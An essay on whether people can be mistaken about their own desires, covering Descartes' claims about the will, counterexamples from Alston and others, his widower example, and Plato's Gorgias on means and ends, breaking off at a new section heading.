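# Can we be wrong about what we ultimately want? Descartes' account of the will and the cases against it

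## What it would mean to know one's own desires without error

In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. René Descartes held that someone who wills or desires a thing cannot be mistaken that she does, and philosophers have disputed ever since how far he was right. Their examples tend to be ordinary, such as a student who sincerely says, "I want to be a doctor." Philosophers call a sincere statement about one's own state of mind an avowal. The question is what in the student's avowal could be false.

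A woman who says she wants to be a doctor may fail the entrance examination, or qualify and hate the work, and still have been right about what she wanted. Her statement is false only if she lacks the desire or it differs from her description of it. With some desires, such a mistake hardly seems possible. Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* starts from Zeno Vendler's remark that asking people how they know they want to go to the movies is as silly as asking how they know they are in pain. The question sounds less silly when asked about a career. Perhaps her family has talked of her as the future doctor since she was six, and she has mistaken their wish for her own. Or perhaps she does want to be a doctor, but only to please her father, and she has never noticed that this is her reason.

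### Means and ends

To keep those two suspicions apart one needs a definition, and the philosopher Elliott Sober supplies it. A person S wants *m* solely as a means to *e* if and only if:

1. S wants *m*;
2. S wants *e*;
3. S wants *m* only because she believes that *m* will help her get *e*.

A desire that fits this definition is instrumental. A desire is ultimate if the person wants something for its own sake, whether or not they also want it as a means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* notes that some writers prefer the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic." An earlier wording of the definition, which Brunero quotes from Sober's 1998 book with David Sloan Wilson, referred to a means to satisfying the desire for *e*. The newer wording is better, since people who want bread seldom think about whether their desire for it is satisfied.

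In Sober's example, a woman wants to drive her car because she wants to get to the bakery, and she wants to get to the bakery because she wants bread. At each step, a desire and a belief together produce a further desire, so if she learns that the bakery has closed, she no longer wants to drive there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* argues that if she wanted everything for the sake of something else, the explanation of her desires would be circular or never end, so at least one of them must be ultimate. The argument doesn't help her find out which one, and it may well not be her desire for bread.

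People can also want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. They want to be rid of pain because they dislike it, which is about as clear an ultimate desire as anyone has. But pain also makes it hard to concentrate, so someone who takes an aspirin before an afternoon's work may want relief for both reasons. The definition needs the word "solely" because of such cases.

The clause about *why* S wants *m* makes self-knowledge difficult. The student can know that she wants to be a doctor, and that she wants her father's approval, just by knowing which desires she has. But to know that she wants medicine solely for his approval, she has to know what sustains that desire, including whether she would still want medicine if she stopped believing it would please him. She can imagine that situation and guess, but she cannot simply notice the answer. She faces the same difficulty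 if she says she wants medicine for its own sake, because she is then denying that her belief about her father is the whole explanation.

One kind of desire doesn't fit the definition well. A student who wants to spend her life caring for the sick may want to be a doctor because a doctor's life would be an instance of what she wants, rather than a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls this a "realizer desire." Someone who hesitates when asked whether she wants medicine for its own sake may have a desire of this kind but no good word for it.

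### Never wrong and never unaware

"She cannot be mistaken about her desires" is ambiguous between two theses:

- **Infallibility:** if S believes that she has a desire, then she has it.
- **Self-intimation:** if S has a desire, then she knows, or at least believes, that she has it.

*Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston, 1971) explains the difference using the textbook analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something when she believes it, is justified in believing it, and it is true. If she is infallible on some subject, her believing something about it guarantees that it is true and that she is justified. If she is omniscient, Alston's word for someone whose states are self-intimating, the truth of something on that subject guarantees that she believes it and is justified. Both guarantees are logical, so exceptions are supposed to be impossible, not just rare.

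Either thesis can hold without the other, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* points out. Suppose Ana is right whenever she forms a belief about what she wants, but she rarely considers the question. She has wanted to leave her course for a year without realizing it. Ana is infallible, but her desires are not self-intimating. Tom knows about every desire he has, so his desires are self-intimating. But he also falsely believes that he wants to be a doctor, so he is fallible. A person's beliefs about her desires would match her desires exactly only if both theses were true of her.

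Infallibility in this form does not guarantee that a person is right when she denies having a desire. "I don't want him to fail" is such a denial, and "I want this only for your sake" is one too, though less obviously, because it denies any other motive. Self-intimation, the thesis that a person who has a desire knows that she has it, would rule out these mistakes. The nineteenth-century philosopher Sir William Hamilton thought this thesis too obvious to need an argument: "when I desire, I must know that I desire."

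Alston's counterexample is a mother who keeps her daughter out of society so that the girl will not become a rival. The mother sincerely denies wanting this and says she only wants to protect her daughter from harm. If the story is right, she has a desire she does not know about, and her desire to protect her daughter is absent or much weaker than she supposes. One may question who is entitled to overrule her denial, but Alston says only that such a case seems possible, and a possible case is enough to refute the thesis that such mistakes are logically impossible.

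An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) relies less on psychoanalysis. Kate trusts her therapist, so she believes him when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. In fact she trusts her mother, so she has a false belief about her own attitude and overlooks the one she really has. Defenders of infallibility can reply that Kate took her belief from somebody else, and that they meant only beliefs reached by introspection, meaning whatever way of learning about one's own current mental states is open only to oneself. This reply is reasonable if they can say in advance which beliefs those are. If they wait until a belief turns out false and then deny that it came from introspection, they protect the thesis from counterexamples by emptying it of content.

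According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all philosophers and psychologists now reject infallibility even in the restricted form, but narrower claims survive. Sydney Shoemaker defended a self-intimation thesis for beliefs and desires. He held that a person who has such a state, and has the concept of it, will become aware of it under certain conditions, such as when she reflects on the matter. Ana would be a counterexample only if she had asked herself about her course and still come up with nothing.

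David Armstrong drew a more sweeping objection from some of Wittgenstein's remarks, that it makes no sense to call a person right where she cannot be wrong, so infallible knowledge would not be knowledge at all. This objection seems too strong, because someone who thinks "I am thinking" cannot be wrong, yet she appears to know something.

### Knowing better than other people do

The weaker claim that people have privileged access to their desires keeps much of what makes Descartes' claim attractive. A person has privileged access if her way of knowing her desires is better than anyone else's, even if it can be wrong. (Gilbert Ryle, who coined the phrase, used it for the strong doctrine he was attacking, which combined infallibility and self-intimation.) Byrne illustrates the weaker claim with an office worker, Jim, who believes that he wants tea and that his colleague Pam wants coffee. Jim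 has good evidence about Pam, since she usually has coffee at this hour and is walking toward the kitchen. But she has already had her coffee and wants a chocolate biscuit. It is much harder to describe a situation in which Jim is wrong about wanting tea. People also have a reason beyond politeness to take his word for it, since he will drink the tea and look pleased if someone brings it.

Byrne allows that desires are probably less secure here than beliefs. The examples are that Jim wants to run the company, or to stay single for life, and it would not be unusual to doubt whether Jim really wants these things. "I want to be a doctor" is more like these examples than the tea example.

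Privileged access is compatible with every error in the table below, provided that other people would make more of them.

| Error | Example | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Believing in a desire one lacks | A student believes she wants to be a doctor because her family has always said so; she has no such wish. | Infallibility |
| Missing a desire one has | A man wants his brother's business to fail and has no idea that he does. | Self-intimation |
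| Taking a means for an end, or the reverse | A student thinks she wants medicine for its own sake; she wants it only to please her father. | Infallibility about ultimate desires (in the reverse case, their self-intimation) |
| Mistaking what the desire is for | A man thinks he wants to move back to his home town; he wants to be young again. | Both |

The student who mistakes a means for an end is still right that she wants to be a doctor. She may also know that she wants her father's approval for its own sake, and have failed only to see that she wants to be a doctor in order to get it. The man who pines for his home town is worse off, because he thinks he has a desire he lacks and overlooks one he has. Both mistakes come from a single feeling.

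### Desires that are out of mind

A standing desire is one that a person has even when she is not thinking about it, as the student still wants to be a doctor while she is asleep. An occurrent desire is present to mind now, like Jim's desire for tea. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire counts a desire as occurrent if it is having any effect at the moment, so an unnoticed wish for a new inkstand would be occurrent while it made someone clumsy with the old one. Some philosophers think that only occurrent desires are real, and that a standing desire is just a readiness to have them. On that view, it is hard to explain much of what people do without reintroducing standing desires under another name.

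Self-intimation cannot require a person to be thinking of each desire for as long as she has it, because people keep their desires while they sleep. Its defenders can answer that the student's knowledge is standing too, and that she need only be asked. But asking may not be enough. Byrne describes Pam, who has a new colleague's name on the tip of her tongue but cannot produce it. Nothing she does suggests that she thinks she knows it, yet it comes to her on the train home, so she must have believed all along that his name was Andy. If a belief can be out of reach in this way, it is hard to see why a desire could not be.

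Infallibility seems most plausible for an occurrent desire that comes with a feeling. But most ultimate aims are standing desires that last for years. When the student asks herself whether she wants to be a doctor, she is aware of at best one episode of such a desire.

### What a desire is

How much room there is for error also depends on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva 2021) argues for the default view, that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever would probably secure it, provided that one's beliefs about how to get it are true. This view easily accounts for the sleeping student, because people keep their dispositions while asleep. It has more trouble with wanting never to have been born, since nothing one does could bring that about, and some of its supporters reply that this is a wish rather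 than a true desire. The view also makes self-knowledge harder to explain. A disposition is partly a matter of what one would do in circumstances that have not come up, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge notes, one does not seem able to find that out just by looking inward.

Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure. On a simple version, a person who wants something is disposed to be pleased when she believes it has come about. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues instead that she is disposed to feel pleasure in the thing when she imagines it. Part of the argument rests on an invented character, Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again but would lose all interest if she learned that she was going to, or that she never would. Smithies argues that Charlotte does want to watch it, although neither piece of news would please or upset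 her. Smithies also favours the theory because it explains how people know what they want, which they do by imagining having it and noticing how they feel.

On the evaluative theory, to want something is for it to appear good, meaning attractive but not necessarily moral. People can usually tell how things appear to them, so this theory too seems to leave less room for mistakes than the motivational one. Pineda-Oliva objects that a desire normally ends once a person believes it is satisfied, while the appearance of goodness need not. For example, a newly qualified doctor no longer wants to become a doctor, even if having become one still looks good to her. Other theories explain desire in terms of attention or reward-based learning, and on holistic theories, a person wants something if she shows enough of the usual signs of wanting it.

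Suppose the student feels happy whenever she pictures herself on a hospital ward, but repeatedly misses application deadlines though nothing prevents her from applying. On Smithies's theory, her claim that she wants to be a doctor is true. On the motivational theory, it is probably false, even though she reports her feelings accurately, unless a fear or a stronger desire is holding her back. A holistic theorist could say that she half wants to be a doctor, and that neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right.

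## Descartes on the will, and his case of the widower who is secretly glad

Descartes counted desire as an act of the will, and he thought that people are aware of every such act while they perform it. He never stated this as a single thesis and argued for it. He made the relevant remarks between 1637 and 1649, mostly while arguing for other conclusions, such as that God exists or that the mind is distinct from the body. Some remarks support infallibility, some support self-intimation, and a few seem to count against both.

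### The texts on his side

Descartes's best-known remark on the will and error is in the Third Meditation of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). The narrator has resolved to doubt whatever he can, and he sorts his thoughts to see which kinds can be false. Some are like pictures, such as the thought of a goat or a chimera. Others add something to the picture, as when he wants the thing, fears it, or affirms that it exists. He writes that there is "no fear of falsehood in the will itself", because even if he desires something wicked or something that does not exist, it is still true that he desires it. He concludes that he has to guard against error only in his judgements.

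A man who longs to meet a mermaid is wrong if he thinks there are mermaids, but his longing is not wrong in that way, because longing is not a claim about anything. It doesn't follow that he can't be wrong about whether he has the longing, since "I want to meet a mermaid" is a judgement, and Descartes has just said that falsehood occurs in judgements. He has shown only that if a man desires something, it is true that he desires it. Nobody would deny that, and it supports neither infallibility nor self-intimation.

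The Second Meditation offers better support for infallibility. The narrator lists the things he does as a thinking being: he doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wishes, imagines and perceives. He asks whether any of these is less certain than his own existence, even if he is always asleep and his creator is doing everything possible to deceive him. His examples of wishing are that he wishes to know more and not to be deceived. The argument works well for doubt, since a man who doubts whether he is doubting is doubting. It doesn't carry over so easily to wishing, because if someone wonders whether she wants to be a doctor, that doesn't by itself mean she wants to be one.

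Self-intimation appears in the Second Replies, where Descartes defines thought as whatever is in us in such a way that we are "immediately conscious of it" and adds that all operations of the will are thoughts. He includes the word "immediately" to exclude the consequences of thoughts, such as voluntary movements, which begin with a thought but are not thoughts themselves. If he is right, nobody wills anything without being conscious of it. But the definition alone cannot establish this, because someone who believes in unconscious desires could accept it and reply that such desires are not thoughts. Descartes rules out that reply by stating that *all* operations of the will are thoughts, but he gives no argument for this.

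In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes repeats the definition in article 9 of Part 1 and adds an example. "I am walking, therefore I exist" is a bad argument if walking is something the legs do, because a dreamer can think she is walking while she lies in bed. The argument is safe if "walking" means only her awareness of walking. In John Veitch's translation, *Selections from the Principles of Philosophy*, this knowledge is "manifestly certain" because it concerns nothing outside the mind. The definition in article 9 therefore supports self-intimation, and the example supports infallibility. Descartes doesn't apply the example's distinction to wanting, but one can. "She wants to be a doctor" may describe how she is disposed to act over the next ten years, or something present to her mind now. Her wanting is as certain to her as the dreamer's awareness of walking only in the second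 sense.

Article 32 supports neither thesis, but it brings desire into the argument. Descartes divides thinking into perception and volition, and he lists "desire, aversion, assertion, denial and doubt" under volition. He groups these together because he thinks of the will, as he describes it in the Fourth Meditation, as the ability to affirm or deny, pursue or avoid, what the intellect presents. A person who desires a thing takes a stand in favor of it, much as a person who asserts a claim does. So whatever Descartes says about knowing our acts of will also applies to our desires.

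He made his plainest statement last, in *The Passions of the Soul* (1649). Article 19 reads, in Jonathan Bennett's translation, "We can't will anything without thereby perceiving that we are willing it". This is self-intimation in so many words. Descartes goes on to say that the perception and the volition are really the same thing, and this gives him infallibility of a kind too. If perceiving that I will something just is willing it, I cannot perceive a volition that isn't there. (Hume later made a similar claim about all the actions and sensations of the mind.)

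### Two things that he calls desire

Article 86 of the same book complicates this account by defining desire as a passion. For Descartes, a passion is something the soul undergoes, usually because of "animal spirits", the fine, fast-moving particles that he believed run through the brain and nerves. Desire in this sense is an agitation that disposes the soul to want, for the future, things it represents to itself as agreeable. A volition, by contrast, is something the soul does. The main effect of the passions is to move the soul to will whatever they have prepared the body to do, but Descartes insists that they cannot compel it. A frightened soldier may feel a powerful urge to run and still will to stay where he is. If he says "I want to run", his statement is true if it describes the urge but false if it describes his will.

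Descartes thinks that people cannot be wrong about the urge either, though for a different reason. In article 26 he says that passions are so close to the soul that it cannot feel them unless they are as it feels them. A dreamer may think she sees something that isn't there, but if she feels sad in the dream, she is sad. Two articles later, he says that the people most strongly stirred by their passions are not the ones who know them best, and that the soul's close tie to the body makes passions confused and obscure. Both remarks can be true, because someone in a rage can be right about how it feels and still be slower than others to recognize it as jealousy.

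Descartes also allows that people often don't know why they feel as they do. He says we are cheerful in good health and fine weather because of movements in the body, not because of anything we have understood. We can likewise be sad because something is wrong in the body, without knowing that anything is wrong. This matters for ultimate desires because we have to know why we want something to know that we want it only as a means. He is careful even about where volitions come from, saying in Article 17 that we experience them as coming directly from the soul and, *apparently*, from nothing else.

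### How the will can cause error

In the Fourth Meditation, Descartes blames human error on the will. He argues that a good God made us, so our errors must come from our misuse of what God gave us. The intellect only presents ideas, and error in the strict sense cannot occur there. Error also requires judgment, an act of will by which a person accepts or rejects what the intellect presents. The will has a much wider range than the intellect, so people accept things they do not clearly understand, some of which are false.

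People can know their own will even when it leads them into error. A man who judges that a distant square tower is round is mistaken about the tower, but not about having made a judgement. In article 42 of the *Principles*, Descartes considers the related puzzle that people err by their own will although nobody wants to err. He answers that choosing to accept something that happens to be wrong is different from wanting to go wrong. He adds that eagerness for the truth often causes the error, because it makes people judge before they understand. Such a person may know that she wants the truth but have chosen a bad means to it.

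This theory of error has an awkward consequence for his own claim about the will. Put together with article 19 of the *Passions*, it yields the following argument:

1. To perceive that one wills something is the same event as willing it, so neither occurs without the other.
2. To *believe* that one wills something is to make a judgement, which is a further act.
3. People can make judgements that go beyond what they perceive.
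4. So a person can believe that she wills something when she does not.

The Fourth Meditation does not exempt judgements about one's own mind from the third step. In article 66 of the *Principles*, Descartes writes that we know our sensations, emotions and appetites vividly, provided that our judgements include no more than we are inwardly aware of. People break this rule even with pain, when they judge that the pain they feel is in the foot. In his view this is a mistake, because pain exists only in the mind. We can construct a similar mistake about desire. The student feels drawn to medicine and judges that medicine itself draws her, when she is aware only of the pull.

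Descartes is therefore entitled to a conditional claim, that a person cannot be wrong about her own will if she judges only what she clearly and distinctly perceives about it. This leaves open how often people manage to do so, and he does not seem to have thought it came naturally. In the Second Replies, he asks his readers to go on considering their own minds for as long as it takes to acquire the *habit* of perceiving them clearly, which suggests he thought people could be wrong about their own minds.

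### Two texts that pull the other way

In Part 3 of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes writes that many people don't know what they believe, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he says. He explains that the act of thought by which one believes something is different from the act by which one knows that one believes it, and often one occurs without the other. He has decided to live by the opinions of the most sensible people around him while he looks for something better. To find out what those opinions are, he decides to pay more attention to what people do than to what they say, both for this reason and because few people are willing to say everything they believe.

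Although he is talking about belief rather than desire, the difficulty remains, because seven years later he listed assertion next to desire as an act of will. If people cannot will anything without perceiving it, it is hard to see how they could accept an opinion without knowing that they do. Perhaps he changed his mind, since he had not yet published his theory of judgement in 1637. He may instead have meant settled opinions that show in conduct and seldom come to mind, but he wrote of an *act* of thought by which one believes, which counts against this reading. The best way to reconcile the texts is probably to distinguish perceiving from knowing. A person is always aware of accepting an opinion as she does so, but to know that she holds it she has to turn her attention to the fact and describe it correctly, and she may do neither. On this reading, self-intimation is only a thesis about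 awareness and does not guarantee that she has a belief about what she wants.

The other text is the Fourth Replies, Descartes' answer to the theologian Antoine Arnauld. In the Third Meditation, Descartes had argued that he has no power to keep himself in existence, because he would certainly be conscious of such a power if he had it. Arnauld objected that a child in the womb has the power to think but is not conscious of that power. Descartes conceded that we are not always actually conscious of the mind's powers, though we become conscious of one as soon as we set out to use it. But he maintained that we are always actually conscious of the mind's acts. He thought that even an infant is conscious of its thoughts when it has them, and merely fails to remember them later.

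### The widower

In article 147 of the *Passions*, Descartes describes a husband who mourns his dead wife, though he would be sorry to see her come back to life. The funeral display saddens him, and so does the absence of someone whose company he was used to. Remnants of love or pity may stir in his imagination and bring genuine tears to his eyes. Yet he feels "a secret joy in the innermost depths of his soul", so powerful that the sadness and tears cannot weaken it.

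Descartes tells this story to show that our well-being depends mainly on commotions that the soul produces in itself, so that passions coming from the body need not do us much harm, though readers may take it for a story about self-deception. His next example is the theatre, where people enjoy being made sad. The widower has several states at once, and Descartes treats them differently.

| State | What it is in Descartes's scheme | How the widower might misjudge it |
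|---|---|---|
| Tears | A movement of the body | He takes them as proof that he wants her back |
| Sadness | A passion, which the funeral and her absence arouse | He puts all of it down to losing her, when some of it comes from the black cloth and the music |
| Love or pity | Passions that revive in his imagination | He mistakes what is left of his love for the whole of it |
| Secret joy | A commotion that the soul produces in itself | He pays it no attention, or calls it tiredness |
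| Not wanting her back | An aversion, and so a volition, if he considers the matter | He never asks himself, or he lets his tears answer |

The widower's joy is the hardest to classify. It seems to be the purely intellectual joy that Descartes describes in article 91, which the soul arouses in itself when it enjoys a good that its understanding represents as its own. Movements of the animal spirits do not cause this joy, so it isn't a passion in the strict sense. Descartes says that it arises through an action of the soul, and elsewhere he calls the soul's actions volitions. But he does not say that the joy is itself a volition, and it would be odd if he did, since the widower is glad because he has got something he regards as good, not because he has decided to be glad.

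Descartes says that the widower feels the joy, so on the simplest reading he is keeping it secret from the other mourners. On that reading he misjudges nothing, since he knows that he is both sad and glad. If anyone is mistaken, it is the neighbours, who see his tears and conclude that he would do anything to have his wife back. Descartes had already given a reason to distrust this sort of inference. If a friend pretends to strike at our eyes, we blink, even though we know he is joking and are trying not to. The body can weep in the same way, without the will playing any part.

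Suppose, though, that the widower tells his sister he would give anything to have his wife back, and believes it. Descartes doesn't say that this happens, but his theory allows it. The man cannot feel the joy without being aware of it, but he can still make a judgement that goes beyond what he perceives. The funeral encourages him to do so, because his grief is conspicuous, everyone around him assumes that he wants her back, and the belief reflects well on him. He would then be aware of being glad and have a false belief about what he wants. Something like this surely happens to people, so one can be aware of a feeling without taking notice of it, and awareness protects the widower from error much less than it first appeared to.

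A further difficulty is that Descartes' account implies the widower should know what he is glad about, whether it is his freedom, the quiet in the house or the money. Intellectual joy requires the understanding to represent some good as one's own, and Descartes says in article 93 that when this joy brings the ordinary feeling of joy with it, the cause is quite obvious. That implication is the least believable part of the account, because a man may well feel lighter in the weeks after a funeral and be unable to say why. Descartes could treat that man's joy as a passion with an obscure cause, like cheerfulness in fine weather, but then it would no longer be the inner joy that the example was meant to illustrate.

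The story also doesn't settle what the man wants for its own sake. If he wants only a quiet house, his wife's death matters to him only because it has brought him one. One could test this by asking him to imagine that she has come back to life and settled happily in another town. If the thought doesn't trouble him, he never wanted her dead for its own sake. He may know that he is glad without ever having imagined this. He may not even have wished for her death while she was alive, because people are sometimes glad of things they had never thought of wanting.

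### Whether Descartes held the infallibility thesis

Commentators have usually assumed that Descartes thought we are infallible about our own mental states. *Descartes' infallibility thesis* (2003), an article in the journal *Philosophical Inquiry*, quotes two of them. Wilson attributes to him the view that a person's judgement about her own mental states "cannot be erroneous", and Radner the view that whoever believes she is in a mental state is in it. The article starts from a version on which sincere reports of one's mental states are necessarily true. This version is harder to defend, because a speaker who chooses the wrong word can make a false report of a true belief. The article argues that Descartes did hold an infallibility thesis, in a sense that has to be stated carefully, and that the thesis is more plausible than his critics have claimed.

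The case against attributing the thesis to Descartes, at least without restriction, rests on his texts about error. If every belief about one's own mind were true, people could not be wrong in placing a pain in the foot, and the many who do not know what they believe would at least never be mistaken when they thought they knew. A thesis restricted to clear and distinct perceptions of one's own will fits these texts much better, but it is just an instance of his general rule that whatever we perceive clearly and distinctly is true. That rule also covers geometry, so a person's knowledge of her desires would be no more infallible than her knowledge of triangles. It would still have one advantage, because the narrator of the *Meditations* can doubt arithmetic as long as he supposes that a powerful deceiver may have made him, but finds that he cannot doubt his own wishing in this way.

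Readers also disagree about how Descartes relates certainty to truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, he defines knowledge as conviction based on a reason so strong that no stronger reason could ever shake it, and he does not say that the conviction must also be true. At one point he asks why it should bother us if something we are perfectly convinced of appeared false to God or an angel. Some readers conclude that he was after unshakable certainty and not truth as such. Harry Frankfurt proposed instead that by "truth" Descartes meant the coherence of our beliefs with one another, but later withdrew the proposal because he could find no text to support it. The encyclopedia reports that no interpretation has won general acceptance. If the first group is right, nothing could give someone who is certain of what she wants a reason to doubt it,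 but it doesn't strictly follow that she cannot be wrong.

The texts mostly indicate that Descartes firmly believed we are aware of every act of will. He said less about beliefs about those acts, and Wilson's and Radner's formulas, taken without restriction, are stronger than he needed or could consistently hold.

### Acts of will and lasting aims

All of this concerns what a person is willing now. In the Second Meditation, Descartes is certain of his existence only while he is thinking, and in the Third he argues that no moment of a life depends on the moments before it. Likewise, he can be certain that he now wishes not to be deceived, but he can't be certain in the same way that he wished it yesterday.

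An ultimate desire is usually a standing one. For most of the time that the student has wanted to be a doctor, she has performed no act of will about medicine. In article 161 of the *Passions*, Descartes describes virtues as habits of the soul that dispose it to have certain thoughts but are not themselves thoughts. A standing desire looks very similar. If it is a habit and not a thought, neither his definition of thought nor article 19 implies that she is conscious of it.

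Descartes could extend the claim by drawing on his reply to Arnauld, where he said that we become conscious of a power as soon as we set about using it. Perhaps the student likewise becomes conscious of a standing desire as soon as she asks herself what she wants. But she can't test for a desire the way she can test for a power. If she wonders whether she can picture a hospital ward, she can try, and succeeding settles the question. She may also find the ward attractive when she pictures it, but that feeling lasts a few seconds and may come more from the television drama she watched last night than from the aim that has governed her choices since school.

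Descartes does describe one lasting state of the will as something a person can feel. The generous person, in Descartes' sense, feels in himself "a firm and constant resolution" to use his freedom well. He can certainly feel resolute, but he can't tell from that feeling whether his resolution is constant, because that depends on what he does next month, when keeping it is inconvenient.

The student's memory of having decided does not reliably fill the gap. In article 44 of the *Principles*, Descartes names reliance on memory as a very common cause of error. People accept a claim because they remember once seeing clearly that it was true, when in fact they never did. He was thinking of claims in philosophy and science, but the description fits the student well enough. At sixteen she told her family that she wanted to be a doctor, and she has repeated it ever since because she said it then,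 though she may never have examined whether it was true.

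## Taking chalk for cheese: errors about means

A hungry man sees a lump of chalk on a kitchen shelf, takes it for cheese and says, "I want that." Unlike Alston's jealous mother, he isn't deceiving himself about a motive, and nobody has talked him into anything. But when he bites into the lump, he will probably say that it isn't what he wanted, which sounds like an admission that he was wrong about a desire.

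His reasoning has three steps:

1. I want to eat some cheese.
2. That is cheese.
3. So I want to eat that.

The second premise is false, but the conclusion can still be true. Someone who believes that whales are fish, and that all fish live in water, concludes correctly that whales live in water. So the fact that the lump is chalk shows that the man has a bad reason for thinking he wants it, but doesn't settle whether he does.

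The step to the conclusion is also loose, since a man who wants some cheese needn't want every piece he sees. And he may be doing two things when he takes that step. He may be acquiring a desire, as Sober's driver comes to want to drive because she wants bread, or he may be working out that he has one. People usually do both at once, but only the belief can be true or false. (Strictly, eating the lump would be an instance of eating cheese and not a step toward it. If that seems to matter, suppose that he wants the lump in order to stop feeling hungry.)

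### Plato's tyrants

The best-known argument that a man who takes a lump of chalk for cheese doesn't want the lump comes from Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925). Polus, a pupil of the orator Gorgias, admires orators and tyrants because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates replies that these people do what they think best but not what they wish, and Polus calls the answer monstrous.

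Socrates starts with a patient who takes medicine on his doctor's orders. The patient wishes to be healthy, not to swallow the medicine. A merchant who goes to sea wishes for wealth, not for the danger and trouble of the voyage. Walking and sailing are neither good nor bad in themselves, and people do them for the sake of something good. Socrates thinks the same is true of killing and banishing. People do these things because they think they will be better off, so they wish to do them only if they really will be. A tyrant who has a man killed, and is worse off for it, has not done what he wished.

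This argument relies on an objective reading of "want", on which a person wants a means only if it would really serve her end. On this reading, the hungry man doesn't want the lump, because eating it would not serve his end, so his statement "I want that" is false.

Socrates' opening examples suggest the stronger claim that we want only the end, never the means. If the patient wishes only for health, he doesn't wish to take the medicine even when it works, and the hungry man wouldn't want the lump even if it were cheese. Barney points out in *Plato on the Desire for the Good* that Socrates wavers over this before he allows that people do want a means when it is beneficial.

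Barney also identifies where the argument seems to go wrong. If someone asks the man in the kitchen beforehand whether he wants the lump if it isn't cheese, he will say no, meaning that he would leave it alone if he *thought* it wasn't cheese. Socrates needs him to mean that if it isn't cheese, he doesn't want it now, whatever he thinks it is. A tyrant can likewise agree that he doesn't want to kill his enemies if it won't benefit him, without conceding anything about what he wants when he wrongly believes it will. Polus rightly hesitates at about this point in the dialogue.

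The objective reading also makes it hard to say what moves the tyrant. Polus' favourite example is Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother. If Archelaus didn't want to do these things, then thinking them best must have moved him as a desire would, without being one. Barney solves this by taking Socrates less literally. People want what seems good to them, and in wanting it they are trying to get what really is good. Archelaus does have the desires he acts on, but by acting on them he fails to get what he most deeply wants. Barney concedes that this may look too weak, because it no longer strictly follows that Archelaus acts unwillingly. If Barney is right, Plato gives little support to the claim that the hungry man has no desire for the lump.

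### Wanting as being moved

On the motivational reading of "want", a person wants whatever she is moved to get. The man reaches for the lump and would be annoyed if someone else took it first, so he wants it and is mistaken only about what it is.

Goldstick (2002), in *Interests*, observes that when misinformation leads people to think that one thing is a good means to another, it gives rise to desires in the same regular way that information does. Goldstick cites this part of the *Gorgias*, but uses the word "interests" for what would be good for a person. Something is in her interests if she would, on balance, want it once she knew enough about its possible effects that learning more would not change her mind. So the lump is not in the man's interests, although he wants it.

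According to PhilArchive's abstract of Goldstick's *Interesy obiektywne* (1988), everyone has at some time decided that they were mistaken in desiring something. That is surely true, but it is easy to confuse with the claim that people can be mistaken about what they desire. Someone can be mistaken in wanting a thing, because it is bad for her, and still be right that she wants it. When the man spits out the chalk, he has found out that he was mistaken in wanting it, but not obviously that he didn't want it.

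What he says afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. He may say "I never wanted that", but he may just as easily say "I wanted it until I tasted it." Gregory argues in *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* that people sometimes have good conversational reasons to deny desires that they think they have. We have a great many desires, including faint ones such as a desire to become a hermit, and we would confuse people if we reported them all. The man who says "I never wanted that" may just mean that he wanted cheese.

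Gerasimos Santas, whose discussion Barney uses, distinguishes the intended object of an action from its actual object. If someone at dinner wants pepper but reaches for the salt by mistake, pepper is the intended object and salt is the actual one. Other scholars have raised the case of Oedipus, who wants to marry Queen Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. He wants to marry her under the description "the queen" but not under the description "my mother". In the same way, the hungry man can want to eat "that" without wanting to eat chalk. A friend who catches the diner's hand and says "You don't want that!" makes sense, because she is speaking of the pepper he intended to get.

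### Which reading Descartes' critics need

The chalk can be a counterexample to infallibility only on the objective reading, because only then does the man believe he has a desire that he lacks. The objective reading also yields a counterexample to self-intimation if we reverse the story, so that he mistakes cheese for chalk and walks past it.

| Reading of "want" | He takes chalk for cheese | He takes cheese for chalk |
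|---|---|---|
| Objective: he wants what would really serve his end | He doesn't want the lump but believes that he does | He wants the lump and has no idea that he does |
| Motivational: he wants what he is moved to get | He wants the lump and knows it | He doesn't want the lump and doesn't think he does |

Alston's criticism, by contrast, depends on the motivational reading. The mother who keeps her daughter out of society is supposed to be moved by a wish she doesn't know she has, and she can have that wish whether or not her plan is any good. If hiding the girl made the neighbours so curious that she became a rival sooner, the objective reading would imply that the mother never wanted to keep her at home, though she worked at it for years. So a critic can't use both the mother and the hungry man against Descartes without changing the meaning of "want" between the two cases.

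Descartes has a good reply to the critic who relies on the chalk example. The man affirms that the lump is cheese, and he desires it. These are two acts of will, and only the affirmation is false. Whether the lump would satisfy the man's hunger is a fact about the lump, and Descartes never supposed that people could learn such facts by attending to their own wills. He allowed in the Third Meditation that someone can desire a thing that doesn't exist, so a desire for a thing that isn't what it seems would hardly trouble him.

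The reply works less well for the version of his view in *Descartes' infallibility thesis*, on which a person's sincere *reports* of her mental states must be true. The man's report contains the word "that", and what "that" refers to depends on what is on the shelf. If a trick of the light has fooled him and the shelf is empty, it isn't clear that he has reported a desire for anything. A Cartesian can retreat to "I want cheese", or to "I feel drawn to what I seem to see", as Descartes retreated from claiming that he was walking to claiming that he was aware of walking. But this saves the thesis by excluding many of the reports people most care about, such as "I want this house" or "I want that job".

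### Petrol taken for gin

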